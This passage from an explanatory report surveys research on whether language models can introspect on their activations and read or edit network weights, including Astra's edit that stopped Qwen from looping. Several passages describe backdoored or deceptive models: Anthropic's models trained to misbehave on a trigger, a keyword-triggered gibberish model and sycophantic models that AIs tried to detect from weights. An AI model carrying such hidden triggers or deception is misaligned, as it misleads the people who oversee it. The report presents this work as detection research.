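A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary network of the same ability, so a training run that would otherwise cost $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the best models, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Developers can therefore partly follow Yudkowsky's advice to build only what they understand,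 but at present this means accepting a much weaker AI.

Sparse networks may also help people read ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at every layer. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network. The ordinary network then became much more likely to predict the other mark. This was a preliminary test on a small network with a simple task. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description.

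### Doubts about reading a stand-in

Sparse autoencoders and replacement models share a weakness, because people read a stand-in instead of the model itself. Two networks can give the same output by different methods. Barez and colleagues conclude that the original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable such readings are by rewording sentences for five small open models. Even replacing one word with a synonym often changed many of the strongest features, and with them the explanation a person would have given. Some of this instability came from the model rather than the stand-ins in the case of GPT-2, which they examined most closely and which predicted a different next word after 21% of these small changes. But they also found that GPT-2's stand-ins matched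 it less and less well in its later layers. Training one of these stand-ins with a different method reduced the largest error they could not rule out by about 90%, so better tools may solve part of the problem.

Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone can control it. Barez and colleagues note that a change that works in one setting can fail in another, and that a model may have a backup for whatever researchers remove. An AI trying to improve its own weights would face the same problem, even if it had correctly identified the part to change.

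A partial reading is enough for some purposes. Anthropic's researchers once trained models to behave well until they met a certain trigger and then misbehave. Ordinary tests could miss this, but the researchers could later detect it from the models' activations. They did not need to understand the rest of the model, as they would if they wanted to redesign it.

The amount of material to read is also growing. Training the stand-in for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours on specialized chips, and then somebody has to study the results. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) cites Anthropic's J-Lens, a 2026 tool that produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model writes. The paper suggests leaving much of this work to language models, which could be useful even if they were no better at it than people, because so much of it is repetitive.

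## Can a language model report what happens inside it?

Yudkowsky expected an AI to observe parts of its own thinking that people cannot observe in theirs. Language models readily describe how they think, so researchers can ask one how it did a task and check its answer against its activations.

Anthropic's researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with an attribution graph of its computation. The graph showed that Haiku works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit on two separate paths. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for instance, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. But according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Haiku's explanation was that it had carried the 1.

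The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. It could imitate explanations that people had written, but it had to find its own way of adding. If so, Haiku would have described carrying the 1 no matter how its network added the numbers.

### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four conditions that a model's report about its internal state must meet to count as introspection.

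| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | Haiku says that it carried the 1 |
| Grounding | The report would be different if the internal state were different | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because its training taught it to say so |
| Internality | The state affects the report directly, and not through text the model has already written | A model notices that its last few sentences were all about bread, and concludes that it is obsessed with bread |
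| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it says so | Somebody stimulates the neurons that make a model say "love", and it says "I am thinking about love" |

In the last example, the model may have begun with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer the question, and the stimulation may then have determined the noun that followed. The model could have produced that word without first recognizing a thought about love.

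To get around this, Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. An urge to say "love" would not by itself make the model say "yes", so a model that answers correctly must have done something further with its internal state. He considers this only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a different test, under which a model introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The argument for seed AI depends on something close to this, because an AI that knew only what an outsider could easily find out about it would have no special advantage in improving itself.

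### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same data to predict the first one's responses. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that was missing from the data.

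Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested what models know about language. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can compare two sentences' probabilities to see which one it treats as more natural. Song and colleagues also asked the models directly and checked their answers against these probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from how similar models are to each other. The two results are compatible because only Binder and colleagues had trained their models for the task.

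A model might have a clear advantage at predicting its own behavior without any insight into how it works. A person can predict what they will order at a restaurant by imagining the menu and seeing what appeals to them, without learning how their brain chooses. A model may similarly predict its answer by partly working it out. Any program can predict its own output perfectly by running itself, but this does not help it find a better algorithm.

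Some trained habits are easier for models to describe. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to make decisions by giving each consideration a randomly chosen importance. The models could report these numbers fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. So a model can sometimes state a fact that training has stored in its weights. But it may have learned that fact about itself along with the habit, in which case it could report the fact without observing itself make a decision.

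### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested introspection more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. To inject the concept of bread, he first gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that roughly stands for bread. While the model was processing an unrelated text, he added a multiple of v to its activations h at the same layer:

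h_new = h + α·v,

where α sets the strength of the injection.

In the unrelated text, which did not mention bread, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a 3% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 trials. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

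Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its answer. When the injected concept was "vegetables", it lost track of the question and said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When the concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything, then remarked that the ocean was calm. In one trial it was denying an injection when it wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, noticed the odd word, and changed its answer. The new answer was accurate but failed the condition of internality, because the model relied on a word it had already written.

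Opus 4.1 also needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey showed that a model can use its earlier activations even when it isn't asked to introspect. He asked for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, forced the model to answer "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations while it read the sentence, it often accepted the word as its own, and in one case made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept after the forced answer had no such effect. The model was apparently checking the word against what it had been about to say, but changing its earlier activations could make that check give the wrong answer.

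Models also have some control over their activations. When Lindsey told them to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, the pattern for aquariums became stronger, and it was weaker when he told them not to. Yudkowsky imagined a stronger version of this ability in Aisa, an AI that gives more computing time to its useful processes. Controlling activations doesn't change a model's weights, so the model is no better at anything afterwards.

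### How a model comes to say yes

No developer had trained these models to detect injections, so researchers wanted to know how they did it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with 500 concepts. The researchers found "gate" features in the model's later layers that make it answer "no" by default. Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", each of which responds to disturbances in a particular direction. An injection activates some of these carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset 200 of the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

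Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This is easier to explain, because adding the pattern for bread near the end of a network makes the model more likely to output "bread".

The ability to tell injections from ordinary trials came from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the ability first appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the better answers alone did not produce it.

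Training can also hide the ability. When developers teach models to refuse some requests, the models also learn to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations behind refusals, and Gemma's detection rate at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single list of numbers to add to Gemma's activations at all times. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa got better results by adjusting the weights, reaching at best 95.5% for detecting an injection of a new concept and 71.2% for naming the concept.

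In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". This kept a model from getting answers right by leaning toward "yes". They scored only the first thing the model wrote, so it could not get clues from its own answer. Three small open models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for random guessing among the positions.

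These averages are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues used the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. In some versions of the task, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also often failed to answer "none" when there was no injection. With the digits shuffled, it was right in only 13% of those trials.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts that make up an attention step. A group of 32 heads affects whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers made those later heads attend to a different position, the models most often reported that one. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal events, as the grounding condition requires.

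### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), philosopher Harvey Lederman and linguist Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They report that Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one.

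When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. Both models' guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If a model had been reading the injected concept imperfectly, its mistakes should have resembled that concept, as a person who glimpses a wolf might say "dog".

The timing of the guesses also suggests that Qwen detected the injections without identifying the concepts. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, and right ones between about 15 and 43 words in, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, Qwen still detected nearly as many injections, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Qwen seems to detect a disturbance and then guess, and to guess right mainly when the injection is still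 pushing it toward the right word.

Some of the detections were probably just a tendency to say "yes". In 29% of injection trials in one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the real question than to either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively concluded that the models can introspect. They compare the models to people, who often make up plausible explanations of their own behavior without realizing it, according to a 1977 account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

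Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubted that even the detection involved looking inward. In Lindsey's experiment, the only unusual trials were those with altered activations, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Lindsey's result had held for both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but the two models often called these new trials injections too. Even when given "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

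Singh and colleagues also reexamined an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model these examples, and had it sort new sentences. Models did this well, but simple classifiers that saw only the words did just as well, because the groups largely followed what the sentences were about. The models could therefore have succeeded without access to their own activations.

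Singh and colleagues take their standard for introspection from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its activations, and Singh and colleagues ask whether it also represents them as its own states. They point out that correct answers alone can't show whether it does. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large would often be right without understanding anything about them.

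Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal state is a form of introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Their own task rules out clues in the text, since the words are the same wherever the injection is. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Either way, an AI that wanted to improve itself would need to do more than detect an unusual state, because detection does not show what is wrong or how to fix it.

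### Eight models at chance

The most negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) by Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. He took more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. He altered a model's activations while it read an ordinary test question, for example by deleting some of them or adding noise, and asked the model whether anything had changed. In matched trials, he asked the same thing but altered nothing.

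Ferrara measured success by a number called AUROC. Suppose somebody picks one trial with an alteration and one without, and g is how strongly the model's report in each points to a change. Then

AUROC = P(g with alteration > g without) + ½·P(the two are equal).

A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Qwen2.5 7B always answered that nothing had changed, so every pair was a tie and it scored exactly 0.5 in the test of all eight models. Mistral 7B nearly always answered that something had changed, which is no more informative.

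In a larger test of these two models, with 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007. A monitor with that score would rank about 5,007 of every 10,000 pairs correctly, compared with 5,000 for random guessing. The test of all eight models had only 508 pairs and was also at chance overall.

The missing information was present inside the models. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell altered trials from unaltered ones. The probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral at the layer he had altered, and made no mistakes on 48 test cases at later layers. He also trained a copy of Qwen to report one kind of alteration, and it then gave the right answer in all 200 test trials. The alteration also showed up in the ordinary Qwen's stated confidence that nothing had changed, which averaged 0.86 when this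 was true and 0.62 when it was false.

Ferrara's eight models included Llama 3.1 8B, which Zou and colleagues had found could locate injected concepts far better than chance. Zou and colleagues chose a layer and strength to suit the model. Ferrara mostly made other kinds of changes, and in the test of all eight models he made them at a single layer. When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size as their concepts, their models could not locate those either. Ferrara's result therefore does not refute theirs or Lindsey's. He also tested no model nearly as large as the most capable ones. But his result suggests that a model that can report one kind of internal change may be unable to report another that a simple classifier finds easily.

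### Where the dispute stands

In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues published *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, which tracked whether a model's activations held information about a disturbance, and whether the model could report it, over the course of training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which sentence it was, a question that random guessing gets right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the model's activations.

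| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

So the information was available long before the model could report it. A probe could recover some of it even before training, when the weights were random, and found the right sentence in 37.2% of trials. In separate tests on random networks, a weaker trace remained 256 tokens after the end of the list. A strong disturbance affects later tokens through attention, even in an untrained network.

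Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can locate a disturbance without any general ability to inspect itself, because it only has to learn to read an obvious mark. They do not rule out introspection, and a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the same mark. The results also depend heavily on the setting. For the results in the table, the researchers applied a disturbance four times the size of typical activations at the first layer. When they applied it at layer 6, the finished base model was right only 37.7% of the time.

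The positive results hold up better than the harshest critics suggest. Some models report some changes to their activations even when the text contains no clue to them, and researchers can alter the reports by intervening on particular parts of the network. It is still unclear whether models meet Lindsey's condition of metacognitive representation, because nobody has shown that a model represents its own state as such before reporting it.

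### From a disturbance to an algorithm

In all the injection experiments, researchers disturbed a network from outside and asked a question with a short answer. A "yes" or "no" conveys at most one bit of information, and picking one of nine numbered sentences conveys about 3.2 bits. But a description of how Haiku adds would have to cover the two paths, what each computes and how the network combines their results. Similarly, people can notice a headache and say where it hurts without knowing how their brains add.

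Addition is also part of a model's normal operation, so a mechanism that detects anomalies should not be expected to respond to it. Such a mechanism would also miss an inefficient algorithm that the network has always used, which is the kind of flaw an AI would most need to find to improve itself.

Training might close some of this gap. In 2025 Belinda Li and colleagues used answers from existing interpretability tools to train models to describe their own features and to predict how changes to their activations would affect their output. The models could then answer some new questions of the same kinds, and a model usually explained itself better than a different model did. This is some of the best evidence that a model has an advantage in understanding itself, though the descriptions covered small pieces of the computation and not whole algorithms.

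This kind of training requires correct explanations, and researchers have few of them for large models. They could instead reward a description for how accurately it predicts the model's behavior. For example, if Haiku described its two paths correctly, it should be able to predict that disabling the path for the last digit would leave its sums roughly the right size but often wrong in that digit.

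## Can a language model read and edit the weights of another network?

On November 2, 2026, four researchers at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could work directly on a network's weights, much as a programmer works on code. They called this weight-space programming. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it in plain English to say what they did, repair them, or write new ones. Astra could not use gradient training. Within weeks, other groups had repeated all eight experiments, and most of the results held up. But much of Astra's success came from translating known methods into weights, or from running the network and trying things, and less came from reading the weights that training had produced.

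### The eight experiments

| Task | Weights in the network | Help besides the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | None | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | None | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language of a small text model and find the attention heads that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | Right language in 6 of 6 attempts, and all the copying heads |
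| Repair a controller whose car stalls at a ramp | 171,664 | A recording of one failure | Successes rose from none to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Write networks that play three simple games | About 20,000 | None | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps at all three games |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 batches of games | Beat a trained network of the same size after 50 batches |
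| Tell which of two language models is sycophantic (flatters its users) | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 right |
| Make a language model better at math | 0.8 billion | Python, up to 50 batches of runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra picked out the sycophantic model in all three pairs once the researchers let it see the models' attention patterns on texts it wrote. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

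Honnibal (2026), a computational linguist, objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the experiments used completely different techniques. Astra worked from raw numbers in its prompt, with no tools, in only three of them: naming the game, naming the shape and repairing the car's controller. The largest network in those three experiments had 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote Python programs to analyze the weights, as a human engineer would.

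In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorted the results by strength of evidence. The repaired car, the written networks and the improved math scores are based on hundreds or thousands of trials, and anyone can check them because the MIT group released every prompt, reply and line of code. The claims about reading weights are based on a handful of correct answers and Astra's own explanations of what it did. Maier also noted that Astra ran only once for most of the written networks and for each version of the math experiment, so nobody knows how much a second run would have differed.

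### Writing a network is like compiling a program

Breakout is a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Astra was given the rules and source code of a simple version and wrote a network for it in one reply. That network scored 517 points, while the researchers' network, trained for 500 million steps, scored 25. This comparison makes Astra look better than it should, since other researchers have trained networks to score about 680 on a similar version. At the other two games, Asterix and Seaquest, the networks trained for 500 million steps beat Astra's.

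In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a team at the Alan Turing Institute asked Astra for three more Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra was not recalling a network it had seen, the team also asked for networks to play on a mirrored board and an upside-down one. These averaged 515, although a network for the ordinary board scored almost nothing on either of these boards.

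Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's first Breakout network are nonzero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The Turing team gave the weights to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each to translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the team tested.

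This network is therefore as legible as good source code, but only because a language model designed it as a program and then converted the program into weights. The Turing team tried recognizing handwritten digits, a task for which nobody knows a short program. Astra's networks identified 50% of the digits correctly, compared with 82% for a method that matches each image to the average image of each digit and 97% for a trained network of the same size.

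Repairs can work the same way. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks. One network controlled a simulated moon lander that hovered and never landed. Claude raised its success rate from 0% to 86% by cutting off the trained units and putting in a landing routine that Claude remembered from a popular software library, so it did not need to find out what was wrong with the old network. Astra's repair of the car was less drastic. It added a path through a few units that backs the car up and then lets the trained network drive.

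Writing weights without testing them is also risky. In one of Kundu's experiments, Claude could try its Breakout network only five times. The last trial revealed a mistake, which Claude corrected before submitting the new version untested. That version never served the ball and scored 0, while an earlier one would have scored about 32.

### How Astra stopped Qwen from looping

The math experiment is the only successful one in which Astra changed a language model. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model that reasons at length before answering, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

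Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the released logs. Astra first wrote four short pieces of sensible reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and, at one layer, recorded the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. It then subtracted the average activation for the sensible texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, u, is a list of 1,024 numbers giving the direction in which Qwen's activations move when it loops.

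Astra then looked for weights that push the activations that way. In each layer, the step that processes words separately ends with a matrix W. If w_1, w_2 and so on are the columns of W, and h_1, h_2 and so on are the activations that reach it, the layer adds

Wh = h_1·w_1 + h_2·w_2 + …

to the residual stream. The number uᵀw_j, which one gets by multiplying the matching entries of u and w_j and adding up the products, measures how strongly column j pushes toward looping. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple α of that push:

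w_j → w_j − α·(uᵀw_j)·u

For a whole matrix, the edit is W → W − α·u·uᵀW. Setting α = 1 removes the direction u from everything the matrix can add.

In a made-up example with two dimensions instead of 1,024, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and let W have the columns (2, 1) and (4, −3). The first column's push along u is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, and the second column's is 0.6·4 − 0.8·3 = 0.

| | First column | Its push along u | Second column | Its push along u |
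|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | (4, −3) | 0 |
| α = 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (4, −3) | 0 |
| α = 6 | (−5.2, −8.6) | −10 | (4, −3) | 0 |

With α = 1, the edit subtracts 2·u, or (1.2, 1.6), from the first column, so that column no longer pushes toward looping. With α = 6, the edit subtracts six times as much, so the column pushes away from looping five times as hard as it originally pushed toward it. The second column has no component along u, so neither edit changes it.

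Astra tried several versions on practice problems. Barry lists the results:

| Columns edited in layers 15 and 19 | α | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 9% |
| All | 1 | 33% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| The 64 per layer that pushed most toward looping | 6 | 55% |

When Astra used a random direction in place of u, Qwen solved only 12.5%, so u is related to looping. Astra kept the version in the last row, which changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. On MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the share of correct answers rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, also rose from 21% to 62%, because it had been looping there too.

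### Other ways to make the same repair

Astra found u in 15 minutes but needed about 8 hours and 28 runs of the model to choose the columns and α. Barry noticed that this second part was a linear program, a standard kind of problem that ordinary software can solve. Astra's edit adds u to the residual stream in an amount v·h, where v has one number for each column. A good v should make this amount clearly negative when Qwen is looping and close to zero when it is not. Barry therefore recorded activations from both situations and looked for the v that makes

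|v_1| + |v_2| + …

as small as possible, subject to

v·h ≤ −δ for looping text, and |v·h| ≤ ε for productive text,

where δ and ε set how strong the push has to be and how much disturbance is acceptable. Keeping the sum small tends to make most entries of v zero, so the calculation also chooses which columns to change. No v met every condition, so Barry allowed violations at a cost. Each calculation took about a minute.

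| Version | Weights changed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Qwen | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with a u from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

For the last row, Barry used a simple detector of repeated text to find u, so the calculation didn't involve a language model. But he used Astra's choice of layers and its recipe for finding u. Astra had done the harder part, which was working out what kind of repair would succeed.

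Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect without changing the weights. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations while it runs, as in the injection experiments on introspection. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Astra's edit is mathematically a special case of such steering, in which the vector's strength depends on the current activations. It also notes that Astra's prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. But it credits Astra with the good idea of finding u from short texts Astra had written itself, which worked much better in the paper's tests than using Qwen's real answers.

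Claude Opus 5.5 solved the same problem by changing how Qwen picks the next token, without removing any internal direction. In Kundu's replication, this raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%. The edits made Qwen's choices more random and adjusted the scores it gives to the word "Wait" and to the marker that ends its reasoning. The added randomness accounts for about a third of the gain, and a user could have got that part by raising the temperature setting.

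Claude's method was also more dependable. With 10, 25 and 50 runs of the model, Claude's versions scored 51%, 55% and 58%, while Astra's scored 12%, 14% and 48%. The two edits were very different, yet both worked, which suggests that the loops are easy to break and that doing so takes little knowledge of how Qwen does math.

### Removing an obstacle and adding an ability

Qwen could already solve many of the problems before Astra's edit but usually got stuck before it finished, so the edit did not teach it any math. Takehi and colleagues made this point and tested it on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that is also bad at math but reaches its token limit in only 8.5% of its answers. In four attempts, each with up to 50 runs of the model, Astra raised Gemma's score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Kundu got the same result with Claude, whose edits lowered the score by 0.8 percentage points, a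 difference that could be due to chance.

One very small model is limited evidence. The Breakout network shows that a language model can add an ability by writing weights, but Astra already knew a short program for that task. Nobody knows a short program for solving varied math problems, so an editor trying to add that ability to Gemma would have had no program to compile into weights.

The difference matters for self-improvement because gains from removing obstacles run out. Once Qwen has stopped looping, the same fix can't improve it further. A seed AI would also have to give itself new abilities.

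Language models are not good at telling from a network's weights whether an edit could bring out a hidden ability or whether the network never learned it. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a set of 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights, and five of the tasks test this distinction. Three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each of the five, which is about what guessing would give. An AI that could not make this distinction might waste much of its effort on edits that cannot work.

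### What the models read in trained weights

Astra's success at naming games depended heavily on the first layer. Each game network receives a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt explained which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Training changes the weights for squares that something visits and leaves the others close to their small starting values. So if the player's large weights all lie along the bottom row, the game probably has a paddle. When the Turing team drew these weights as a heat map, a person could see the paddle too.

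They then trained networks on three games of their own and showed them to Astra. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player was an asteroid falling toward a spaceship that shot at it. Astra identified where the asteroid had to go but never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

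Language models also use remembered facts to fill in what they can't work out from the weights. Kundu trained networks to play four Atari games using the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of a picture. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly found which bytes had large weights, then recalled from published lists what those bytes hold, such as the position of the ball in Breakout. For Ms. Pac-Man, it recalled no list that matched and was wrong all five times. Kundu also added unused inputs and outputs to several small networks to disguise what they controlled. This accidentally gave them all the same number of inputs and outputs as a well-known moon-landing task, and Claude named that task in 26 of 28 attempts.

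The clearest test of this habit is in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, which used networks that classify images. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of vehicles and animals, and the researcher had rearranged its outputs from their standard order. Claude Opus 5.5 found from the weights which four outputs belonged together, and these were the vehicles. But it then named the classes by the standard order, so it labeled automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

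Another network recognized types of land in satellite images with 99.6% accuracy. Claude concluded that it had learned to recognize animals and labeled the output for trees "frog", partly because a feature connected to that output responded to dark green. The paper calls this kind of reading "local arithmetic plus dataset priors". Claude correctly calculated facts about the first and last layers, but guessed what they meant from well-known image datasets. But Claude was working through about 125,000 numbers without a calculator, so the test shows little about what it could do with Python.

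Using Python, language models can read some structures in the middle of a network. In Kundu's version of the test on small text models, Claude found the attention head that copies earlier text in all 15 attempts. It did this by multiplying the weight matrices together, a method interpretability researchers published in 2021, although nobody had mentioned the method to it. But when identifying the language each model had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times and was right only for the five attempts on the English model.

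Takehi and colleagues hoped that AIs could check other models for hidden problems without running them. The Turing team tested this by training a small language model to write gibberish whenever it met a certain keyword. Astra read the weights without Python and picked this model over a clean one in all 10 attempts. When the team instead added the flaw by training the clean model further, Astra picked the right one in 7 of 10 attempts, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the flaw did. In Kundu's replication, Claude identified the sycophantic model from weights alone in all six attempts. Kundu trained his own pairs of models and tested a different AI, so it is hard to say why Claude succeeded where Astra had failed.

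Larger networks are also harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools but did worse with 3,457.

### Which tasks the models can do

The other four groups of tasks in WeightBench cover reading networks, repairing them, writing them from scratch, and compressing them without data. The score for each task runs from 0 to 1, and an edit that damages the network's other abilities by 10% loses a fifth of its score.

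| Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognizing impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the repair tasks. Marasini and colleagues also scored any run that their software flagged for possible rule-breaking as 0. They had not yet reviewed those runs, so the true scores may be higher. Repair is much harder than writing here because the networks to be repaired include language models, and an edit can easily damage something else.

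*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) looks for what separates the possible tasks from the hard ones. Astra attempted 210 tasks on small networks, with several networks for most tasks, and passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts (83%). It could write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times, but it could not train the networks.

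Astra passed all 448 attempts in which the weights fully determined the answer. One such network contained six counters that cycled at different speeds, and Astra had to say when the network's outputs would start to repeat. The outputs could take more than 10^13 steps to repeat, and one run of the network showed only 1,024. Astra read the length of each cycle from the weights and calculated the answer with the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory about combining such cycles. In a simpler case, two counters that repeat every 4 and every 6 steps first return to the start together after 12 steps. Astra solved all 20 problems of this kind without running any of the networks.

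The researchers sometimes shuffled and rescaled the units of these networks after writing them, which made the networks harder to read, but each still had an exact design to recover. Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved networks whose weights came from training. In 228 of those failures, the right answer also depended on how the network would respond to real data that Astra had not seen, such as new photographs.

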